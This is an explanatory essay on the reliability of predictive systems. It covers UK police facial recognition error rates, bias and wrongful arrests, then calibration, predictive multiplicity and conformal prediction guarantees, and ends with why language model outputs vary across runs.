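- Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert and 173 arrests from 470,000 faces in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026.
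- Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports one false match from more than 500,000 faces scanned by London's rail police, and no arrests directly from the technology.

The rail trial and the Croydon pilot had similarly low false positive rates, but the rail trial led to no arrests, so a low rate doesn't make a system useful. London's 2,067 true alerts led to only 962 arrests, because the watchlist also includes people the police only want to check, such as those under court restrictions.

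Eight of the 10 people whom London's system wrongly flagged were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. How surprising the imbalance is depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If the alerts were independent, the chance of eight or more would be below 1 in 10,000 with a share of 20%, but about 5% with a share of 50%.

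### Missed matches

None of these counts shows how many wanted people walked past without an alert. Officers can discover a false alert by checking the person's identity, but a missed match leaves no record. To measure missed matches, testers must know who was in the crowd.

The National Physical Laboratory tested the Corsight system on video from 2022. At five police deployments in London and Cardiff, 401 volunteers mixed with the public and walked past the cameras about ten times each. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge to log every walk. The laboratory later ran the video through the software twice, once with the volunteers' photographs on a watchlist of about 180,000 others and once without them. In the run without them, any alert for a volunteer was false.

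| Threshold | Volunteers found | False alerts in almost 4,000 walks |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 |

At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the system missed about 11% of walks, ranging from 7% to 16% depending on the place and day. London uses different software, made by NEC, so these figures don't apply there. If London's system also missed 11%, its 2,067 true alerts would imply about 250 misses.

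A longer watchlist also produces more false positives, because every extra face on it is another chance of an accidental resemblance. The National Physical Laboratory expects the false positive rate to be proportional to the list's length. At a threshold of 55, the rate would be about 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000 people and 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800. Shortening the list reduces false positives without lowering the true positive rate at a given threshold, but the system then can't find anyone the police removed from it.

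The seven false alerts at a threshold of 55 came from only three volunteers. So the false positive rate of 0.17% is an average across people whose risk on each walk differs. Most people never set off a false alert, while someone who resembles a face on the list may do so repeatedly.

### The police database search

British police also use face recognition after a crime. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, and software from the German company Cognitec searches about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for similar faces. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures how well this software works.

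The laboratory used custody-style, phone and ordinary camera photographs of the same 401 volunteers. The test database contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, black and white men and women. The person had a photograph in the database in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

When the person was in the database, the top candidate was correct in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. That result used no threshold, and without one the software also returns candidates when the person is absent, all of them wrong. With a threshold, the results were:

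| Threshold | Searches that missed a person in the database | Searches for an absent person that returned a false candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |

The volunteers included a pair of identical twins. The software never misidentified one as the other, but their similarity scores were as high as is typical for two photographs of one person. A threshold cannot separate such pairs from true matches. The laboratory left the twins out of the false positive figures.

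The averages combine groups with very different rates. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects. Among black subjects, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The test included only 60 black women, so their exact rate is uncertain, but the difference from black men was statistically significant.

These differences affect how far an officer can trust a candidate. Suppose that, for both white and black suspects, only one search in 20 concerns someone who is in the database. With the same software and the test's rates at a threshold of 0.80, a search that returns a candidate would have found the right person about 99% of the time for white suspects and about 49% of the time for black suspects.

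A false candidate harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. The two are usually from the same demographic group. The actual risk could be higher than in the test, because the real database is about 100 times larger and crime-scene pictures are often worse than the volunteers' photographs. The risk also depends on the threshold the police use, which they have not disclosed.

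### How police forces argued over the threshold

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. According to council documents, the change also cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision within about a month.

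Those two percentages don't show how many useful leads the police lost. Some of the missing candidates were wrong matches, which the change was meant to remove. In the laboratory's test, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of people found by only 7 percentage points. Poor pictures could explain a larger loss in practice, since they can lower the right person's similarity score.

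The choice of threshold depends on the weight given to each error. Suppose half of 1,000 searches are for people in the database. On the laboratory's figures, a threshold of 0.80 would miss 5 of them and return about 14 false candidates. A threshold of 0.85 would miss 13 and return one false candidate, and 0.90 would miss about 40 and return none. If both errors are equally bad, 0.85 is the best of the five thresholds tested. If a missed suspect is ten times as bad as a false candidate, 0.80 is best, and if a false candidate is 50 times as bad as a missed suspect, 0.90 is best. A lost lead directly affects the police, but most of the harm from a false candidate falls on other people.

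Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of London's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the bias. That may be true of the Cognitec software, but a better score could lower both error rates. The government plans to replace the software with an algorithm from the company Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that police should be able to use the new algorithm in 2027, and that the government says independent testing found it highly accurate and free of bias.

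### When police treat a candidate as an identification

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police were investigating a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, and the Cognitec search had matched him with footage of the suspect. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he had never visited the city. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but the police held him for nearly ten hours.

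Choudhury has a beard, and he said the man in the footage was clean-shaven and looked about 18. His solicitor writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) that the database photograph was taken more than four years before the crime. Choudhury had no convictions, and his picture was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him once before, in 2021.

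Thames Valley Police denied that the arrest was unlawful and said officers had based it on their own visual assessment after the match. The force had also told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". One case can't establish that bias was the cause, since the software also returns false candidates for white suspects.

The visual check is weaker evidence than it appears. A search through 19 million photographs picks out the faces most like the suspect's, so even an innocent candidate will often look like the suspect. An officer who notices the similarity has mostly confirmed that the search worked as designed. The candidate's age, his whereabouts that day and any links to Milton Keynes would have been better tests, because the software hadn't used them to select him.

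Under national guidance, officers should treat matches as intelligence, not fact. However, the police inspectorate found in 2026 that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. A match does not meet the legal standard for identification evidence, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. The inspectorate could not establish whether the software's bias had led to any wrongful arrests.

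Similar arrests have happened in the United States. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes how police arrested Richard Dillon in 2023, although he said he had been more than 300 miles from the crime. The authorities later cleared him. CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years.

Police can also arrest the wrong person when the match is correct. In May 2025, an undercover officer in Florida posing as a 13-year-old girl received sexual messages and two photographs of a man. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* reports that face recognition correctly led investigators to the man in the photographs, a supermarket assistant manager, and that they arrested him six days after the online conversation. The sender was someone else, who had taken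 the pictures from the internet. A higher threshold would not have prevented this arrest, because the match was correct.

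## What does a confidence score say about one case?

A loan classifier gives an applicant a score of 0.55, which the bank reads as a 55% chance of default. The applicant will either default or repay, and neither outcome can show that 55% was the right number for them. The bank can only check the score against what happened to other applicants.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if about 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out positive, and the same holds for its other scores. To test this, a developer sorts past cases by score and counts the outcomes. Suppose 1,000 past borrowers fall into four groups (the numbers are invented):

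| Score | Borrowers | Defaults | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.20 | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| 0.31 | 200 | 62 | 31% |
| 0.55 | 100 | 55 | 55% |

Real counts would rarely match this neatly. Even if the true rate is 55%, a group of 100 can easily have between 45 and 65 defaults.

Each row describes a group of people with the same score, only some of whom defaulted. Calibration doesn't determine which score a borrower should get. Since 197 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted, a model that gives everyone 0.197 is calibrated too. A model with perfect foresight would also be calibrated, giving 1 to every future defaulter and 0 to everyone else. These three calibrated models would give 0.55, 0.197 and 1 to the same person in the last row who goes on to default.

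The models do differ in accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. It is 0.158 for the model that gives everyone the same score, 0.135 for the model in the table and 0 for perfect foresight. Calibration is separate from how well a model ranks people. Halving every score in the table would leave the ranking and the ROC curve unchanged, but the scores would no longer match the default rates.

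*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) distinguishes several kinds of calibration. Overall calibration only requires the average score to match the overall rate. Probability calibration is what the table checks. Subset calibration requires the scores to match the outcomes within groups, such as employees or people under 25. A model can fail this requirement even if every row of the table is perfect.

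### One applicant, several groups

Suppose the applicant is an employee aged 23. The bank looks more closely at the 100 past borrowers with a score of 0.55 and finds:

| Group | Borrowers | Defaults | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with this score | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Employees | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| Under 25 | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Employees under 25 | 4 | 2 | 50% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the bank would accept the applicant if it grouped them with other employees, but refuse them if it grouped them with other people under 25. The narrowest group, which seems the fairest choice, contains only four people. Two of them defaulted, which is compatible with a true default rate anywhere between about 7% and 93%. If the bank also matched on occupation, address and marital status, the applicant would soon be the only member of the group.

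One event belongs to many classes, which give it different probabilities. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach described it in 1949, in a passage quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026). Philosophers usually raise it against frequentism, which defines a probability as a frequency in a group. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Hájek argues that the other main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, have their own versions of the problem.

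*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* disputes that this is a problem. On its account, people construct probabilities by making models, and requiring those models to be calibrated connects the probabilities to observed frequencies. On this view, the applicant has no true probability that the 45% and 70% figures are both estimating. This may well be right about what probabilities are, but the bank still has to grant or refuse the loan, and the two figures support opposite decisions.

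A trained model still depends on a choice of comparison group. The loan classifier in effect compares the applicant with people who have the same debt ratio and number of missed payments, because those are its only inputs. If the developer had added age, the same applicant would have received a different score.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives an example in which no amount of data would show a forecaster the probability of rain on a particular day. In one world, the probability of rain is 50% every day. In another, God picked half of all days at random before the start of time, and it is certain to rain on those days and stay dry on the others. A forecaster who has only the dates and a record of which days were wet cannot tell the two worlds apart. Yet the probability of rain tomorrow is 50% in the first and either 0 or 100% in the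 second.

Data can show that a model is wrong about a large group. If a model gave past borrowers under 25 an average default risk of 40%, but 70% of them defaulted, its scores can't all be right. Developers can correct a model until it agrees with the data on a long list of groups, which computer scientists call multicalibration. Roth and colleagues point out that even then, two models can pass the same checks and give very different scores to many individuals.

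### How much can equally accurate models disagree?

Equally accurate models can give different answers for the same individual. This is called predictive multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 90 of the same 100 cases. They never disagree if they make the same ten mistakes, but they disagree on 20 cases, the maximum, if they have no mistakes in common.

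If the mistakes were independent, the two classifiers would disagree on 18 cases on average. The average would be 10 if the votes of all equally good models were calibrated, so that, for example, when 80% of the models answer "yes" to a certain kind of case, "yes" is correct for 80% of those cases. On such cases, a random model is wrong 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, and two random models disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. With calibrated votes, disagreement is therefore as common as error. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, cite this result and write that networks like theirs tend to meet its condition.

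They trained 1,500 networks to classify medical images. The main experiments used five datasets (abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays) and four network designs. For each of the 20 combinations they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer.

Only two of these 1,000 networks were distinguishably less accurate than the best one in their group of 50, judging by whether the confidence intervals for their error rates overlapped. But the networks sometimes disagreed about individual patients. Lockfisch and colleagues counted an image as unstable if even one of the 50 networks disagreed with the rest. By this measure, 1.2% of the blood cell images were unstable with a network design called ConvNeXt, as were 50% of the breast ultrasounds with one called EfficientNetB2. The diagnosis for those patients could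 depend on a random number.

The 50% figure overstates how often two networks disagree. An image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 networks classifies it differently from the rest, so two random networks would agree much more than half the time. The ultrasound dataset also has only 546 training images and 156 test images. With so few test images, error rates of 7% and 17% count as indistinguishable, so some of the "equally valid" networks may have been worse. A stricter test, which compares two networks image by image, did find differences between many of them. For abdominal CT scans with one of the designs, only 12% of the other networks were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. That comparison is also biased, because the best result among 50 networks on a given test is partly due to luck.

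Networks disagreed less on the breast ultrasounds when Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a 5.3-million-parameter network with a more accurate 19.5-million-parameter one. Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of stable images rose by about 13 percentage points. On the blood cells, where accuracy was already 99%, almost nothing changed. Some images in the X-ray data were stable but wrong because all 50 networks made the same mistake. A hospital that compared several networks would miss these shared mistakes, although it would notice the unstable images.

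### Risk scores for prisoners in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It uses 43 features to estimate whether a prisoner will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release, and staff consider the result in decisions such as parole. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) uses data on 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 to build and test alternatives to the tool. These alternatives are simple scoring systems, which add up whole-number points and compare the total with a threshold. The test group was the 1,881 people released in 2019, whose five-year follow-up ended in 2024.

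A search produced 78 models with nearly the same training error and similar differences in error rates between groups such as nationals and foreigners. The models assigned very different points to individual features, but two models picked at random gave the same answer for 91% of people. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. Most disagreements were about people whose total points were close to the threshold.

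Singh and Castillo compare this with a worst case, which they derive by counting pairs of models. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs disagree about that person. Overall disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread evenly over everyone. The scoring systems that the search started from were wrong about roughly 35% of the people in the test. If the 78 models had similar error rates, an even spread would mean that about 27 models were wrong about each person and about 46% of pairs disagreed, compared with the 9% observed.

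So equally accurate models can disagree far less than their error rates allow. Their agreement does not show that their shared answers are reliable. Two models that are each wrong about 35 people in 100, and disagree about only 9, must both be wrong about the same 30 or so. The models were also similar by design. They all had the same form, and none could lower a person's estimated risk because of an unfavourable feature. Singh and Castillo suggest that such restrictions may help explain why they found less disagreement than earlier studies of American data.

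For the disputed cases, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. The effect on the 2019 test was:

| | Initial scoring systems | Lowest of 78 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Reoffenders missed | 17.0% | 31.1% |

Taking the lowest score works much like raising a threshold, in that it reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Accuracy improved partly because the initial models flagged too many people. About 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data, because for releases after 2014 the training data could include only people who had already returned to prison. Singh and Castillo's legal argument for the policy, which is separate from its accuracy, is that doubt should favour the defendant. The prisoner can hardly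 be expected to know that an equally good model would have given a lower score.

### Making two models agree

Roth and colleagues propose using the disagreement to improve the models. Suppose model A gives 200 past borrowers much higher scores than model B does, averaging 0.6 against B's 0.3. At least one model must be wrong about this group, and the bank can check both by counting the defaults. If 80 of the 200 defaulted, the true rate is 40%, so A's average is 20 percentage points too high and B's is 10 too low.

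A has the larger error, so the procedure subtracts 0.2 from its scores for the whole group. This lowers A's average squared error in the group by 0.2², or 0.04. The bank then looks for the next group on which the models differ and repeats the step. Each correction makes one model more accurate, and accuracy can't improve forever, so the process must stop, which happens only when the two models give almost everyone nearly the same score.

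So nobody has to accept two equally good models that disagree about a large part of the population, because the disagreement can be used to improve at least one of them. This is consistent with the studies above, which compared models of a fixed type, because the corrected model may be of a different type. For example, a scoring system that a person could read on one page may gain a list of exceptions.

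*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,517 runs of the procedure on five public datasets about subjects such as credit, income and crime. Each pair of models started with similar accuracy, but their scores differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of people. The theory allowed for thousands of rounds of corrections, but the procedure always finished within seven. In nearly all runs, no disagreements of that size remained on the test data.

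Forecasters can agree and still be wrong, though. Two forecasters who both say 50% every day agree perfectly, but in the world where God has fixed the weather in advance, both are off by 50 percentage points every day. Behzad and colleagues also found that when they reconciled many models one after another, the result depended on the order. On one dataset, two orders gave final squared errors of 0.146 and 0.155. Choosing an order brings back a little of the arbitrariness the procedure was meant to remove.

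Near-agreement between models does not help everyone either. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, one of the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still differ. They admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. But they argue that there are few people like him, so an institution can send these cases to a panel of experts or use whichever score is better for the person.

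### Conformal prediction, step by step

A developer can also attach a range to each prediction and guarantee how often the ranges will contain the true value. The most common method is split conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes it for any kind of model. Suppose a model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and a doctor wants ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time.

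1. The developer trains the model on one set of patients and sets aside 99 others, called the calibration cases.
2. For each of the 99, the developer computes the error, meaning the distance between the predicted and the actual drop in blood pressure.
3. The developer sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Say it is 8 mmHg, the unit for blood pressure.
4. For a new patient, the doctor reports the prediction plus or minus 8. If the model predicts a drop of 12, the range is 4 to 20.

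To find the rank in step 3, the developer multiplies the target by the number of calibration cases plus one, which gives 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If the result isn't a whole number, the developer rounds up.

The extra one stands for the new patient. Imagine adding this patient's error, which nobody knows yet, to the other 99. If the new patient comes from the same source as the calibration patients, the unknown error is equally likely to be the smallest of the 100, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It is among the 90 smallest with a probability of 90%, and in exactly those cases the range contains the true value. In general, for a range C(X) computed from the inputs X, a true outcome Y and a permitted miss rate α:

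P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies to a large neural network as well as to a straight line. A bad model has larger errors, so its ranges are wider. The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, so it fails under distribution shift. It also requires a minimum amount of data. With eight calibration cases and a 90% target, the rule sets the range using the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the only safe range is infinitely wide.

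For a classifier, the method produces a set of answers. The error can be one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. Suppose the cut-off for the loan classifier is 0.62. For the applicant with a score of 0.31, "will repay" has an error of 0.31 and "will default" has an error of 0.69, so the set contains only "will repay". For the applicant with a score of 0.55, the errors are 0.55 and 0.45, so the set contains both answers. This second set is certain to contain the truth, but it doesn't help the bank choose between the two answers.

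### What the average can hide

The 90% is an average over all the randomness in the procedure, including which 99 patients are chosen for calibration. By chance, that choice can make the cut-off too large or too small. With 99 cases, the true coverage (the share of future patients whose ranges contain the true value) typically varies by about 3 percentage points around 90%. With 9,999 cases it varies by about 0.3 points, so a developer with enough data can mostly ignore this variation.

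More data doesn't help with differences between patients. The guarantee is a marginal one, which means that it holds on average over all patients. Suppose the ranges are right for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population, and for only 45% of the rest:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The method's guarantee still holds, but for one patient in ten the doctor's range is wrong more often than it is right. This can easily happen when every range has the same width. If errors follow a bell curve, a range of plus or minus 8 mmHg covers 95% of patients whose errors have a standard deviation of about 4 mmHg, but only 45% of those whose errors have a standard deviation of about 13 mmHg. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which the doctor is never right about patients under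 25 but is right about older patients often enough to meet the overall guarantee.

A patient would rather have conditional coverage, which requires the range to be right 90% of the time for people with exactly that patient's inputs x:

P(Y is in C(X), given that X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for practically every x

Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, proved by others, that rules this out. If a method has conditional coverage for every distribution of the data, and the inputs vary continuously, then its ranges have infinite expected length for practically every input, which makes them useless.

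### Why no method can promise 90% for each patient

No calibration patient has exactly the same inputs as the new one, because everyone's combination of age, weight and blood pressure is unique when measured finely enough. The data therefore contain no information about how outcomes vary among people identical to the new patient. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) gives this as the intuition behind the theorem.

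To see why this makes the ranges infinite, suppose a method usually gives the new patient a range like 4 to 20. Now imagine a second world that is the same except that the drug always lowers blood pressure by 500 in people whose inputs are very close to this patient's. This is medically absurd, but a method that assumes nothing about the data can't rule it out. If only one person in a million is that close, a study of 1,000 people has a 99.9% chance of including none of them. The data then look the same in both worlds, so the method gives the same ranges.

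In the second world, the guarantee requires the patient's range to include 500 at least 90% of the time. Since the method can almost never tell the worlds apart, its range must include 500 nearly as often in the first world, where the true drop may be about 12. The same argument works for 5,000, −300 or any other number. A range that must include each number with a probability of about 90% has an infinite expected length.

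The argument doesn't apply to inputs that repeat. If the bank rounds debt ratios to one decimal place, many past borrowers will have a ratio of 0.8 and one missed payment, and the bank can make a separate guarantee for them. But that guarantee covers a group of people who can still differ in ways the bank didn't record, which is the reference class problem again.

The theorem limits what a developer can guarantee, but it doesn't determine how well a method works on real data. Drugs don't behave very differently in one patient in a million for no reason, so a good model with sensible ranges may come close to 90% coverage for nearly everyone. The developer can't prove this without assuming something about the data.

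### Guarantees that are still possible

A weaker goal than 90% coverage for each individual is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to use ranges that are wrong for only 1% of all patients. Even if all the mistakes fall in a single group of that size, they affect at most 10% of it. But 99% coverage requires much wider ranges. With the 99 calibration patients above, the cut-off would have to be the largest of the 99 errors. Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better than this if it has to work for every possible group and every possible distribution.

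The proof depends on allowing completely arbitrary groups. A patient cares about similar patients and has little reason to worry about a group whose members share nothing medically relevant. Useful guarantees become possible if the developer chooses a limited set of groups beforehand. The simplest way is to divide patients into separate groups, for example by age, and run the conformal method in each. Every group then needs its own calibration cases. Dividing 100 calibration patients into ten equal groups leaves ten in each, and the 90% cut-off for ten cases is the largest error among them. Later methods allow groups to overlap, so a woman under 25 can have one guarantee as a woman and another as a person under 25. She has no guarantee for women under 25 specifically unless the developer included that group.

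Lee and Ren instead treat the miss rate as varying from patient to patient and limit its overall size in a way that penalises unevenness. In the example with 95% and 45% coverage, the miss rates are 5% and 55%. Their average is 10%, but their root mean square, which gives more weight to large values, is 18%. If everyone had a miss rate of 10%, both figures would be 10%. A limit on the root mean square therefore makes it hard for a method to offset a high miss rate in a small group with low miss rates elsewhere. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the distribution, but it applies to a smoothed miss rate, which averages over patients with similar inputs, and some patients can still have high miss rates.

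The remaining option is to make an assumption about the data, such as that similar patients have similar outcomes. If this holds, the developer can learn about a new patient from the nearest ones, and coverage for each patient approaches 90% as the data grow. The assumption is reasonable in much of medicine, but it gives no guarantee for a fixed number of patients. The data also can't fully confirm it, because the theorem depends on exceptions too small to detect in the data.

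### The effect of a treatment on one person

A doctor choosing a treatment wants to know how much better this patient will do with the drug than without it. *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (Tao, Zhou and Yang, 2026) shows that any method with even a marginal guarantee for this difference, such as 90% coverage on average over all patients, must produce ranges of infinite expected length. The result assumes, as such studies usually do, that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the drug is unrelated to how they would respond, and that everyone has some chance of getting it and some chance of not getting it. It holds even if there are no input features.

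Nobody sees the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment. Suppose half of the treated patients in a trial recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would have stayed ill and stop everyone else from recovering. The trial data would be the same either way, and a larger trial would not help. When the outcome is a measurement without upper or lower limits, the data are compatible with individual effects of any size, so a range guaranteed to contain each person's effect has to include them all.

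Methods that report narrower ranges must therefore rely on further assumptions, and Tao and colleagues show what can happen when those assumptions fail. One earlier shortcut takes ranges that are correct for people in a study, for whom one of the two outcomes is known, and applies them to new patients, for whom neither is known. In a simple simulation, ranges that should have covered 90% of new patients covered only about 75%, however large the study was. The shortcut's inventors had noted that it had no formal guarantee.

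Tao and colleagues also give a method that does work for large samples. It assumes, among other things, that once the recorded characteristics are taken into account, knowing how a patient would do with the drug doesn't help predict how they would do without it. This is a strong assumption because a patient who is robust in ways the records don't capture would probably do better either way. The trial can't test it, because that would require seeing the same patient both with and without the drug.

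## Can a developer know the output before running the model?

A developer can work out any output of the loan classifier with a calculator, or make a table of them all in advance. With debt ratios from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.01 and up to nine missed payments, the table has about 2,000 entries. Nobody could make such a table for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens. The developer has to run the model on a prompt to find out what it prints, and a second run on the same prompt may print something else.

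### Random draws and seeds

Some of this variation is deliberate, because the program usually draws each token at random. A setting called the temperature controls how much the draw favours likely tokens. In the earlier example, the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" are 0.80 to 0.15, or 5.3 to 1, at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, making them 28 to 1. At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the most probable token.

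The draws aren't truly random either, because they come from a formula that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers, lets users fix the seed. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the default seed is 42, and users can get several different but reproducible answers to one prompt by supplying a different seed for each.

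Many services give different answers to the same prompt even with a fixed seed or a temperature of 0, although either setting should make the output repeatable.

### Rounding that depends on other users

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, explains why. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition, and the result can depend on the order of the additions:

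(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first line, the 0.1 is too small to affect any digit the computer keeps, so it disappears.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the answers vary because the server handles several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the software divides up the work, which changes the order of the additions. The lab rejects a common explanation, that the cores of a graphics chip work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, because a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, gets exactly the same result every time.

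Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a chip that has two processors and a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, each processor adds two of the numbers and the chip then adds the two results. If there are four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds their numbers one after another. Suppose the chip rounds to three significant digits and the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4:

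- Alone: (1,000 + 4) + (4 + 4) becomes 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.
- In a batch of four: 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and so do the next two additions, so the result is 1,000.

A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no information passes from one request to another.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on the model Qwen3-235B at a temperature of 0. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in the sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant routines, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

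Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Rounding errors are tiny, so they can only change the choice between tokens whose probabilities are almost equal. They would not make the model choose "Sydney" at 0.15 over "Canberra" at 0.80. But a long answer has many places where near ties can occur, and a changed token becomes part of the input for every token after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they had almost nothing in common.

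### The cost of exact repeatability

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they can't adapt to batch size. In a test on the smaller model Qwen3-8B, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds for 1,000 requests with the ordinary routines, 55 with its first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. SGLang adopted the method within two weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, compared with 62% for the lab's improved version.

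On a shared server, one user who asks for repeatable output can slow down everyone else. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second with a batch of 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

Engineers have since found faster methods. Gond and colleagues generate text with the ordinary fast routines, recompute it in blocks of a fixed size, and discard any tokens that differ. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately, then pad the batch to a constant size with dummy requests. In their test, producing one more token for each of 32 requests took 19 milliseconds with the ordinary routines, 88 with batch-invariant ones and 33 with the dummy requests.

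Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Vosti* that the company DeepSeek built batch-invariant routines into the software that trains its V4 model. The widely used server programs SGLang and vLLM offer them as an option. Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that people still used them mostly for debugging and verification.

These options don't guarantee repeatability for every model. Qin and colleagues compared the scores that a model computes for all possible next tokens, and counted a match only if every bit was the same. They varied the batch size, how the server divided the prompt, and whether it reused earlier results. With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons. With Gemma3-4B, the special modes of both programs failed some comparisons of every type. In one vLLM configuration, only 193 of the 296 comparisons between batches matched. A mismatch doesn't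 necessarily change the text, since the most probable token may stay the same.

Qin and colleagues then wrote a server program, Vosti, and a machine-checked proof that its scores don't depend on any of these variations. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The proof assumes a fixed model, hardware and compiler, so an upgrade could still change the answer. It also doesn't show that the answers are right, since, as they point out, a program that always returns zeros is perfectly repeatable.

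### Reproducing an output and predicting it

If a model's output is repeatable, a developer can reproduce a bad answer and study it. But someone had to run the model to get that answer, and the developer knows of no shortcut that would reliably give the same text with much less computation.

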